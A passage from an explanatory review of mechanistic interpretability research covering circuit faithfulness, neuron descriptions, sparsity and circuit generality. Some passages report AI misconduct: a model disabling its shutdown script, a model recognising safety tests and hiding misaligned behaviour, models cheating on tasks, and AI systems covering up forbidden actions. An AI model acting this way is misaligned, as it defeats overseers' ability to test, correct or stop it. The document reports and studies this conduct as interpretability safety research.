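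The contrast suggests that the tests work, since they detected circuits known to be there. The mixed results for the trained models could mean that the researchers drew the circuits' boundaries badly, or that the circuits have no sharp boundaries. Backup heads are one reason to suspect that the boundaries aren't sharp. A circuit without them isn't the only source of the behaviour, but including them adds parts that usually do little.

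In the same year, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They concluded that the score partly reflects the researchers' choices, because the type of ablation determines what the circuit has to do.

Wang and colleagues, for example, tested the indirect object circuit with ablations that kept the grammar of the template, so the circuit only had to supply the right name. If they had used averages from ordinary text, the circuit would also have had to predict that a name should come next. The same heads in the same model could then have scored much lower.

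The search for a circuit can be unstable, as can the circuit's score. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeated a popular gradient-based search under slightly different conditions, such as a new sample of prompts or different settings, and the circuits it returned varied considerably. Neuroscience has had a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which several research groups used the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results.

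These studies weaken the case for particular circuits, but they don't show that a better standard would lead to more clean ones. Stricter tests would probably reduce the number of accepted explanations. They would also improve the evidence, because a failure would be more likely to reflect the network itself and less likely to result from the method.

### Google DeepMind judges explanations by their use

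Another response is to judge an explanation by its usefulness rather than its completeness. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that its interpretability team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

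The team gives two main reasons. One is that models had become more interesting to study, since they now showed behaviours such as recognising safety tests and cheating on tasks, which earlier models had not. The other is disappointment with the progress of reverse engineering, both its own and other people's. It names several obstacles:

- Superposition remains a problem, especially when features are spread across layers.
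- Models increasingly work through long conversations and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour more complicated to explain.
- SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, so the errors are not just interference.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to read.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

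The team's experience with SAEs illustrates the change of standard. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but could not say afterwards what a given improvement in accuracy was worth. It learned more from trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

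This view's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found the best such direction by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. They had no circuit and understood very little of what else the model was doing.

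This shows that partial knowledge can be useful, but it leaves open whether subtracting the direction caused some of the misbehaviour. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as the awareness of being tested. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely but important to check. A circuit-level explanation of which parts of the network use the direction, and how, would help to settle the question.

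In another case, the team did not need the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

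This approach keeps mainly the last of the four demands on a clean explanation, predicting what interventions will do. The DeepMind team says a test of understanding can be as simple as predicting that a certain change will have a particular effect. The team does not require the explanation to be complete or to cover a whole task. It also discourages work on toy models and GPT-2 small without a convincing reason, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. Most of the clean circuits found so far would fall outside the scope it recommends.

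The team does not rule out full explanation. It writes that more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment, and that reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several. In a footnote, it gives its overall impression that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matters for performance. On that view, clean explanations of the main structure would be possible but always incomplete.

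### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued full understanding of models for longer than most, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also does basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

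Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Researchers have caught some problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that inspect activations directly could catch problems that the written reasoning doesn't show.

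AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to investigate what the model was thinking and why it acted as it did. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and an incomplete explanation of a single incident may be enough to answer them.

The two announcements therefore differ as evidence about why clean circuits are rare. The DeepMind team tried to reverse-engineer networks and found the results disappointing, which is some evidence that the task is hard. Anthropic's reasons would apply even if the task were going well, because a laboratory might still move staff to a more urgent problem. Neither announcement shows that complete explanations do not exist.

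### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He gives two reasons for wanting to understand networks fully, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

Behaviour alone may not distinguish between possible causes. A model that is secretly pursuing its own goals could act just like one that isn't. Gao compares this to fixing a computer program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess at the fault from those, but a debugger shows the whole state of the program, which often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

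The other reason is that future AI systems may be very different from current ones. Knowing why a method works gives people a better chance of predicting when it will fail; without that knowledge, it can stop working without warning. Gao thinks many of the pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

The DeepMind team wants interpretability to have measurable goals, and Gao argues that the ambitious approach has them too. For example, researchers can test a description of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with ones predicted from the description and measuring how much worse the model performs. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing instead of ordinary ablation.

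Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. A test that everything fails can't show which attempt came closest, so researchers use weaker tests and hope to strengthen them over time. This creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than older circuits that passed an easier one. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

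As evidence of progress, Gao compares the circuit in GPT-2 small with those in weight-sparse models. The older circuit's attention heads have 64 channels each, or over 1,600 in total. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also passed a slightly harder test, in which the averages used for ablation came from the models' general training data instead of the task's prompts.

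That is a large improvement under a stricter standard, which is evidence against the idea that clean circuits only appear when the standard is loose. But the comparison is between different models as well as different methods. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers could extend the techniques to existing models. Gao also notes that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

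Gao next wants to build an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018. Patterns found there might make the next model easier to explain, so the method could be useful even if nobody applies it directly to the most advanced systems. Gao admits that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

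One commenter on the essay questions what full understanding would mean. Nobody could hold all the details of a large model in mind. A more modest goal is to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, a researcher would have to rule out that some other part of the model changes it, which again requires knowing about every part. The commenter sees little difference between settling for a well-supported answer and taking the pragmatic approach.

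The two sides still differ on how deep an explanation must go before they would rely on it. Another commenter points out that using a signal from inside a model to correct its behaviour can train the model to hide that signal. A deeper explanation might hold up better because it would let developers fix the cause, but the commenter thinks finding one could take ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

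A third commenter, a mathematician, asks whether a model could have a good explanation for every small region of its inputs but no single explanation for all of them. A researcher who required a single explanation would then conclude that the model was inexplicable, even though each region could be explained separately. The separate explanations would be useful only if there were few of them and if somebody could tell in advance which one applied to a new input.

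## Are the working parts of an ordinary language model few and describable?

An explanation of a model's behaviour has to name parts that people can describe, and few enough of them for a person to follow. If networks are hard to explain, the parts of ordinary language models should be too hard to describe, too numerous, or both. If Cammarata is right, most neurons in these models should at least be describable. Several groups tested these predictions in 2026, mostly by studying neurons.

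### Neurons with two signs

Neurons in recent language models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons of the toy networks. Each computes two different weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate $g$ and an input $u$, and combines them:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

SiLU is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is very negative, with a minimum of about −0.28 in between. Because $u$ can have either sign, so can the activation. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Goodfire's researchers call the two sides of a neuron its poles and describe each one separately.

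Even one pole of a neuron may combine two kinds of response, because a positive activation, for example, can come from a gate and an input that are both positive or both negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who present *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons, point out that the four possible combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions.

### Two hundred neurons for a grammatical choice

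Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which has about 459,000 neurons. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or place the verb inside a clause. They paired each sentence with a version in which the subject was switched between singular and plural.

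To rank the neurons, they needed an estimate of how much each one contributes to the difference between the two verbs' logits. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original and measures the slope at each step. This is slow, and the estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP instead:

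1. Run the model on the sentence and record its activations.
2. Freeze the nonlinear parts at the values they had in that run. These are the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the fraction $1/(1+e^{-g})$ inside SiLU.
3. Calculate how strongly each neuron affects the logit difference in this simplified model, halving the effect wherever two signals are multiplied so that the credit isn't counted twice.
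4. Multiply that number by the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences.

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the logit difference, its score is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

Freezing matters because an ordinary gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. At a gate value of −1.28, SiLU is at its minimum, where its slope is zero, so the gradient would give no credit to the earlier neurons that set the gate. RelP instead treats SiLU there as multiplication by a fixed 0.22, which reproduces the whole output (−1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28), so it passes back credit for all of it.

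Arora and colleagues then returned to the original model, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set each of the others to its average. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and they estimated that roughly 100 were needed to control the choice. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller at the same faithfulness.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, each of which is a sum over thousands of neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The comparison also favoured SAEs by letting a circuit include the SAE's error, which is the part of the activations that its features fail to reproduce and which nobody can interpret.

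Two hundred is a small number, but it applies to one choice between two verb forms, in sentences built from templates, with attention working normally. The connections are harder to follow, since Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 of them among the top thousand neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

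In Arora and colleagues' most readable example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons. To keep the account small, the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. When the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead. The selected neurons clearly do what their descriptions suggest, but the account leaves out the other 234.

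### What single neurons do

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, though the two jobs could differ. Counting weak activations makes the jobs broader. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

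Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. A neuron always writes along the same vector, which could in principle push the model towards two unrelated concepts every time. In Llama 3.1, they found that a neuron did this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By their measure, a neuron can respond in unrelated contexts as long as it contributes one concept, so the result doesn't directly test Cammarata's 90% figure. They also found that a neuron's output vector would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

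Neurons can also be used to detect harmful text without further training. In Shone and Dunlap's tests on safety tasks, neurons chosen for the purpose generally did this better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Tigges and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to describe neurons, in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activations by the earlier parts of the model that cause them and the later parts that use them, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

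AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which passed three kinds of test. A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Simulated activations based on the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The second model could also use the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

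Random text makes for an easy test of a neuron's description, since even one as vague as "legal language" would rule out most of it. Even 95% accuracy can mean many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on 1 passage in 100, and its description is right for 95% of both active and inactive passages. In 10,000 passages, the description would correctly predict 95 activations and wrongly predict 495. A better comparison uses texts that resemble the activating passages but should not activate the neuron, like those in the test DeepTech described.

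The 73% also applies mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3% of its activations, which are the ones their descriptions predict best. That is encouraging, but the rest are largely undescribed, and many small errors could add up.

A similar test using a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave a much worse result for ordinary neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from the texts that activated them most, then used the descriptions to sort new examples into active and inactive. Half the examples were active, so guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in a model trained to keep only its strongest activations scored 0.866, 43% higher than neurons in a dense model with the same loss. The dense model's neurons therefore scored about 0.61, not far above chance.

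The dense model may have had messier neurons than Qwen does, or GPT-4o-mini may have described them badly. Agents that can run experiments should describe neurons better than a model that looks once at the strongest examples. Testing both methods on both models would distinguish these explanations.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

A model's behaviour is easier to describe if only a few of its neurons matter at a time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

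inneratom-ai points out that this calculation leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not touch. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, so the shared expert must have about 500 neurons:

$$\frac{320+500}{4096+500} \approx 0.18$$

Ranking all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also be removed, reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

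inneratom-ai then repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In each one, the question was how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the dense models of Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was much higher. The same happened in every dense family.

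| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers probably overstate how many neurons a model needs, because the test keeps the strongest activations, which may not be the ones that most affect the prediction of the next token. The test also limits the rise in loss to a percentage of the model's original loss, so the limit is stricter for better models. A loss of 3.0 can rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 can rise by only 0.058. This stricter limit may explain some of the increase in the number of neurons.

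The contrast with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons is also smaller than it looks. Their circuit only had to preserve the difference between two logits, whereas inneratom-ai's test requires preserving nearly everything the model predicts about the next token. In "The parents are", the neurons that make "are" more likely than "is" do not also have to make a verb likely. The smaller number is enough to explain subject-verb agreement, but explaining everything that affected a token requires something closer to the larger one.

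In mixture-of-experts models, the router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to any proper name, but the router sends its expert only the names of cities. The neuron will look like a city detector to anyone who examines only the tokens its expert receives. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups.

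The order is still real, since the router is part of the model and the neuron receives only those tokens, but an explanation has to include how the router sorts them. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may differ there.

### Superposition between the layers

If neurons are mostly readable, the overlap that Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks might be somewhere else. Linsefors expects it to be in the residual stream if the model is well trained and close to its full capacity. A model with spare capacity would not have to compress anything.

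*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why neurons might be clean even though a code spread over many neurons could be more efficient. It assumes that natural inputs come from distinct causes, only a few of which are present at a time, and that activations can't be negative. Under those conditions, the best code gives each cause its own neuron, unless there are too few neurons, in which case the best code is distributed. The theorem therefore supports either view, depending on the ratio of neurons to causes, which nobody knows for a language model. The neurons in Llama and Qwen can also have negative activations, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

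Linsefors offers one piece of evidence about the ratio, from a method that looks for a model's parts in its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study that Linsefors also worked on, trained a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They then split each of its weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

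VPD splits a language model into pieces. Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. A small network learns to predict which pieces matter at each token. Training rewards a split in which few pieces matter at a time and the others can be removed without changing the output.

The difficult requirement is that any combination of the unneeded pieces must be removable, completely or partly. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would appear useless in a test that removes all unneeded pieces together. But removing only one changes the logit by 5. VPD therefore searches for the most damaging combinations of removals during training.

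Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD 38,912 pieces, but the final decomposition used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 per token. When they repeated the training at capacities up to eight times the smallest, the number of pieces in use hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever they had room for more. The stable count suggests that VPD's result reflects the model rather than the researcher's choice of dictionary size.

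The model has 4 × 3,072 = 12,288 neurons, which is more than the total number of pieces in use, including those in the attention layers. If the model's MLPs computed many more things than they have neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons. Linsefors takes the lower number of pieces as evidence that the MLPs don't compute that many things.

The count may be too low, though. In Bushnaq and colleagues' results, some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. They also describe a toy network in which 64 circuits share a layer of 21 neurons, and nothing in VPD would cause it to split groups of eight circuits that fit into a single piece. In their language model, the pieces were only somewhat robust to damaging combinations. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the predictions had moved from the original,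 was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 25 after 160 steps. For comparison, setting all the weights to zero gives 67.

VPD also showed that computations in the attention layers are usually spread over several heads. Circuits built from whole heads, like the one in GPT-2 small, may therefore divide the model in the wrong places.

### What learned replacements lose

VPD pieces and SAE features both substitute for parts of a model, so it matters how much of its ability the model keeps after the substitution. An increase in loss is hard to interpret by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues convert the increase into training compute by finding the point in training when the original model had the same loss as the model with substituted parts.

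The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the pieces switched on, the loss was 2.72, which the original model had reached after 82% of its training. Removing random combinations of unneeded pieces raised the loss to 2.84, which the original had reached after 27%. Keeping only the few pieces that mattered at any one time gave losses of 2.94 to 3.02, which the original had reached after only 8 to 12% of its training.

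Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one comparable figure for SAEs, from 2024. When OpenAI researchers replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model performed as if it had been trained with 10% of the compute. VPD caused a similar loss in performance while replacing nearly all of its model's weight matrices. The comparison is rough because the models differ greatly in size and training. GPT-4 is also an old model, and SAEs may have improved since.

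Transcoders allow a closer comparison because Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on the same small model. VPD lost less performance for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, although VPD performed better when the test differed from the training.

These figures also make the 2.9% rise in Qwen's loss look less modest. In the 67-million-parameter model, a 4.8% rise, from 2.71 to 2.84, corresponded to losing nearly three quarters of the training compute, because late in training a model needs a great deal of compute to improve slightly. The relationship between loss and compute could be quite different for Qwen, but researchers could calculate it for any model whose training curve they have.

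Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good descriptions either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for rules to describe SAE units. It found one for 79% of randomly chosen units, but only 26% passed a test on examples not used to write the rule. The rules usually covered only the core of what a unit responds to. Neuron descriptions could fail in the same way, so neurons and SAE units would need to be given the same held-out test to show which are easier to describe.

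### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task

Most of these studies examine neurons one at a time or start with a task that a researcher has chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together in Llama 3.1:

1. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer had most influence on the next token.
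2. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. They divided the linked neurons into groups of up to 128, which they call communities.
4. They tested the groups on another 10 million prompts.

To check the first step, they looked for the 28 neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* had identified in one layer as doing addition. Seventeen were among the 40 neurons with the highest estimates.

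A group of neurons explains a prompt in some set of layers if it passes three tests. Removing the group must change the model's prediction a lot, and removing nearly all the neurons in those layers must too. But the prediction must change very little when the only neurons kept in those layers are the group and a few others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues measured the changes by KL divergence, counting at least 0.7 as large and at most 0.2 as small. If the model had been certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that token's probability had fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 would mean it had fallen to about 82%.

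One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons on prompts ending in "an" gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the neurons that are often influential, while removing the other 86,000 or so in those layers, gave only 0.053.

It also contains a lot of duplication. One neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the behaviour on its own, but removing it from the group makes almost no difference because the other five compensate. Two of those five are enough to do nearly as well. Single ablations are therefore as misleading here as they were for the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Other groups lack this duplication. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

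Overall, the groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. On 3.3% of the prompts, a single group explained the contributions of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. Groups of 16 or fewer neurons were enough for 6.7% of the prompts, so most of the coverage did not depend on allowing groups of up to 128 neurons.

In a classification of the groups, common phrases such as "make up" accounted for 31.3% of the prompts covered, and retrieving information and computing answers for only 2.9%. Most of what the method explained was therefore fairly simple, although it also found groups for addition and multiplication.

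These percentages are a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each prompt, so they would miss a group that reads a number in one place and uses it in another. Their method also assigned each neuron to only one group at each level of detail, even if the neuron works with several. Frequent behaviours were easier to find than rare ones. Still, this study comes closest to measuring how much of an ordinary model has a short neuron-level explanation, because the prompts came from general text and the test counts failures as well as successes. About nine in ten prompts have no such explanation yet, even for a single layer.

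### From describable parts to a describable whole

There is good evidence that many neurons can be described, but the evidence that few of them are involved at a time is weaker and depends on what is being explained. Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take about 400 hours at five seconds each, and going through the connections between them would take far longer.

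Neurons that do the same thing can be described as a group instead of one by one. A few formulas describe hundreds of neurons in the modular addition network, and the six neurons in the "an" group do one job. If the 286,000 neurons fell into a few hundred groups with simple roles, a person could follow the computation. Arora and colleagues see grouping as the next step, but so far Shilov and colleagues' groups cover only part of the computation on a small share of prompts.

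Descriptions that work separately may also fail when used together. Suppose 10,000 descriptions each cause an error of size 1 in some later signal. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their combined size is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. If they all have the same sign, it is 10,000. Testing one neuron at a time can't show which case holds, because all the other neurons keep their real activations.

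A better test would replace all the neurons' activations at once with values predicted from their descriptions, then measure how much of the model's performance remains. Gao proposed this kind of test for descriptions of single features. Researchers could start with one layer, since simulating every neuron would take a lot of compute, then add layers to see how the errors grow. Shuffling the descriptions among the neurons would provide a baseline, and converting the loss into an equivalent amount of training compute would show how much of the model's ability the descriptions don't capture. Repeating the test with one description for each group of neurons would show how short the full description could be.

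The choice of text also matters, and testingthewaters suggests prompts with invented patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, random strings of words, and attempts to get round a model's safety training.

If the model still worked with a few hundred group descriptions per token, it would be hard to argue that ordinary models are too tangled to explain. If it worked only with hundreds of thousands of separate descriptions, Cammarata would be right about the neurons, but we still couldn't cleanly explain whole predictions. If it failed even then, the descriptions would be missing something the model uses. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure by labelling neurons, which would check each description separately but not all of them together.

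## Do circuits hold for new inputs, models and sizes?

Even an accurate description of a circuit may apply only to the prompts researchers used to find it. The trigonometric explanation of the modular addition network covers every possible input, but researchers usually find a language model's circuit using a few hundred prompts in a single model. If models reuse a small number of mechanisms, each clean explanation will also cover new prompts and perhaps new models. But researchers could find many clean circuits and still understand very little if the circuit differs with every change of wording or model.

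### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests circuits for two properties that faithfulness doesn't measure. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter on every example of a task. It is specific if those parts matter more to that task than to other tasks.

They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about a colour named in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each model and task, they

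1. scored every part of the model on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit;
2. defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits;
3. set those parts to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples of each task.

They did this with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and again with single neurons. They also compared two scoring methods, integrated gradients and RelP, which Arora and colleagues used. The table's last column is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

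| Parts | Scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that recurs (median) | Extra damage from the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The two halves of the table weaken different claims. A circuit of heads and MLP layers found for addition may not explain how the model adds, because the same parts matter about as much to science questions and so may be parts that every task needs. Neurons found for addition do matter especially to addition, but they don't describe how the model adds in general, because most of the neurons that matter for one sum don't matter for the next.

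Part of the result for heads and MLP layers follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 234 components, so the top 10% contains 23. In the two Gemma models, the task circuits found with integrated gradients consisted almost entirely of MLP layers. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 MLP layers must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. High consistency and low specificity are then almost guaranteed, so they provide little evidence about the mechanism.

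The neuron result also looks less discouraging in absolute numbers. The models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so each example's circuit contains at least 23,000. The 3.9% that recur amount to about 900 neurons, several times the 200 or so that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement. Many of the other 22,000 may matter very little to the answer and differ between examples for unimportant reasons. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits, and neurons still recurred much less than components did. But their smallest circuits contained 1% of the neurons, which is more than 2,000.

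In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One head attended to the start of the prompt about eight times as much as to the rest of it. The other two attended to the words relevant to each task. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalise, in which case the shared parts are worth studying on their own.

Not every task fits the pattern. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition did not share with another task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, but the other tasks also lost about 25%. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects did not change the models' accuracy on that task at all. SAE features, which they tried only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

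### Several mechanisms under one name

A circuit can score well on a set of prompts as a whole even if the model handles some of them in a completely different way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed this by mixing addition with a task in which the prompt listed which object was in which box and the model had to name the object in a given box.

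| Circuit found in Llama 3.1 8B from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task's prompts, so the model probably does the two tasks differently. But the circuit from the mixture worked on both. About 28% of its connections were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture would have seen one faithful circuit. It was large enough to contain two mechanisms, with about 50,000 of the model's roughly one million connections (5%).

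To find out whether ordinary tasks hide similar mixtures, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants changed the number of people in a sentence, for example, and others changed the sentence from active to passive. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. Both circuits passed this test in 43 pairs, only one passed in 86, and neither passed in seven.

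One-way transfer is weak evidence of different mechanisms. A circuit for adding three numbers may contain everything needed to add two, while the reverse is unlikely. The seven pairs whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction are better evidence, but they are only 5% of the total. Their circuits still had a median overlap of 0.45, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.55 for the other pairs. The variants therefore seem to use partly shared mechanisms more often than entirely separate ones.

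Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts for which similar connections matter before looking for circuits. The grouping separated different tasks perfectly and mostly separated the variants in the seven incompatible pairs. For subtler differences, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every indirect object prompt that a model answered correctly. They found no single circuit for the task in any of three language models. The circuits varied systematically with the structure of the prompt and fell into a small number of groups. A complete explanation could then be a short list of circuits with a rule for which one applies, which would be much shorter than a separate account of every prompt.

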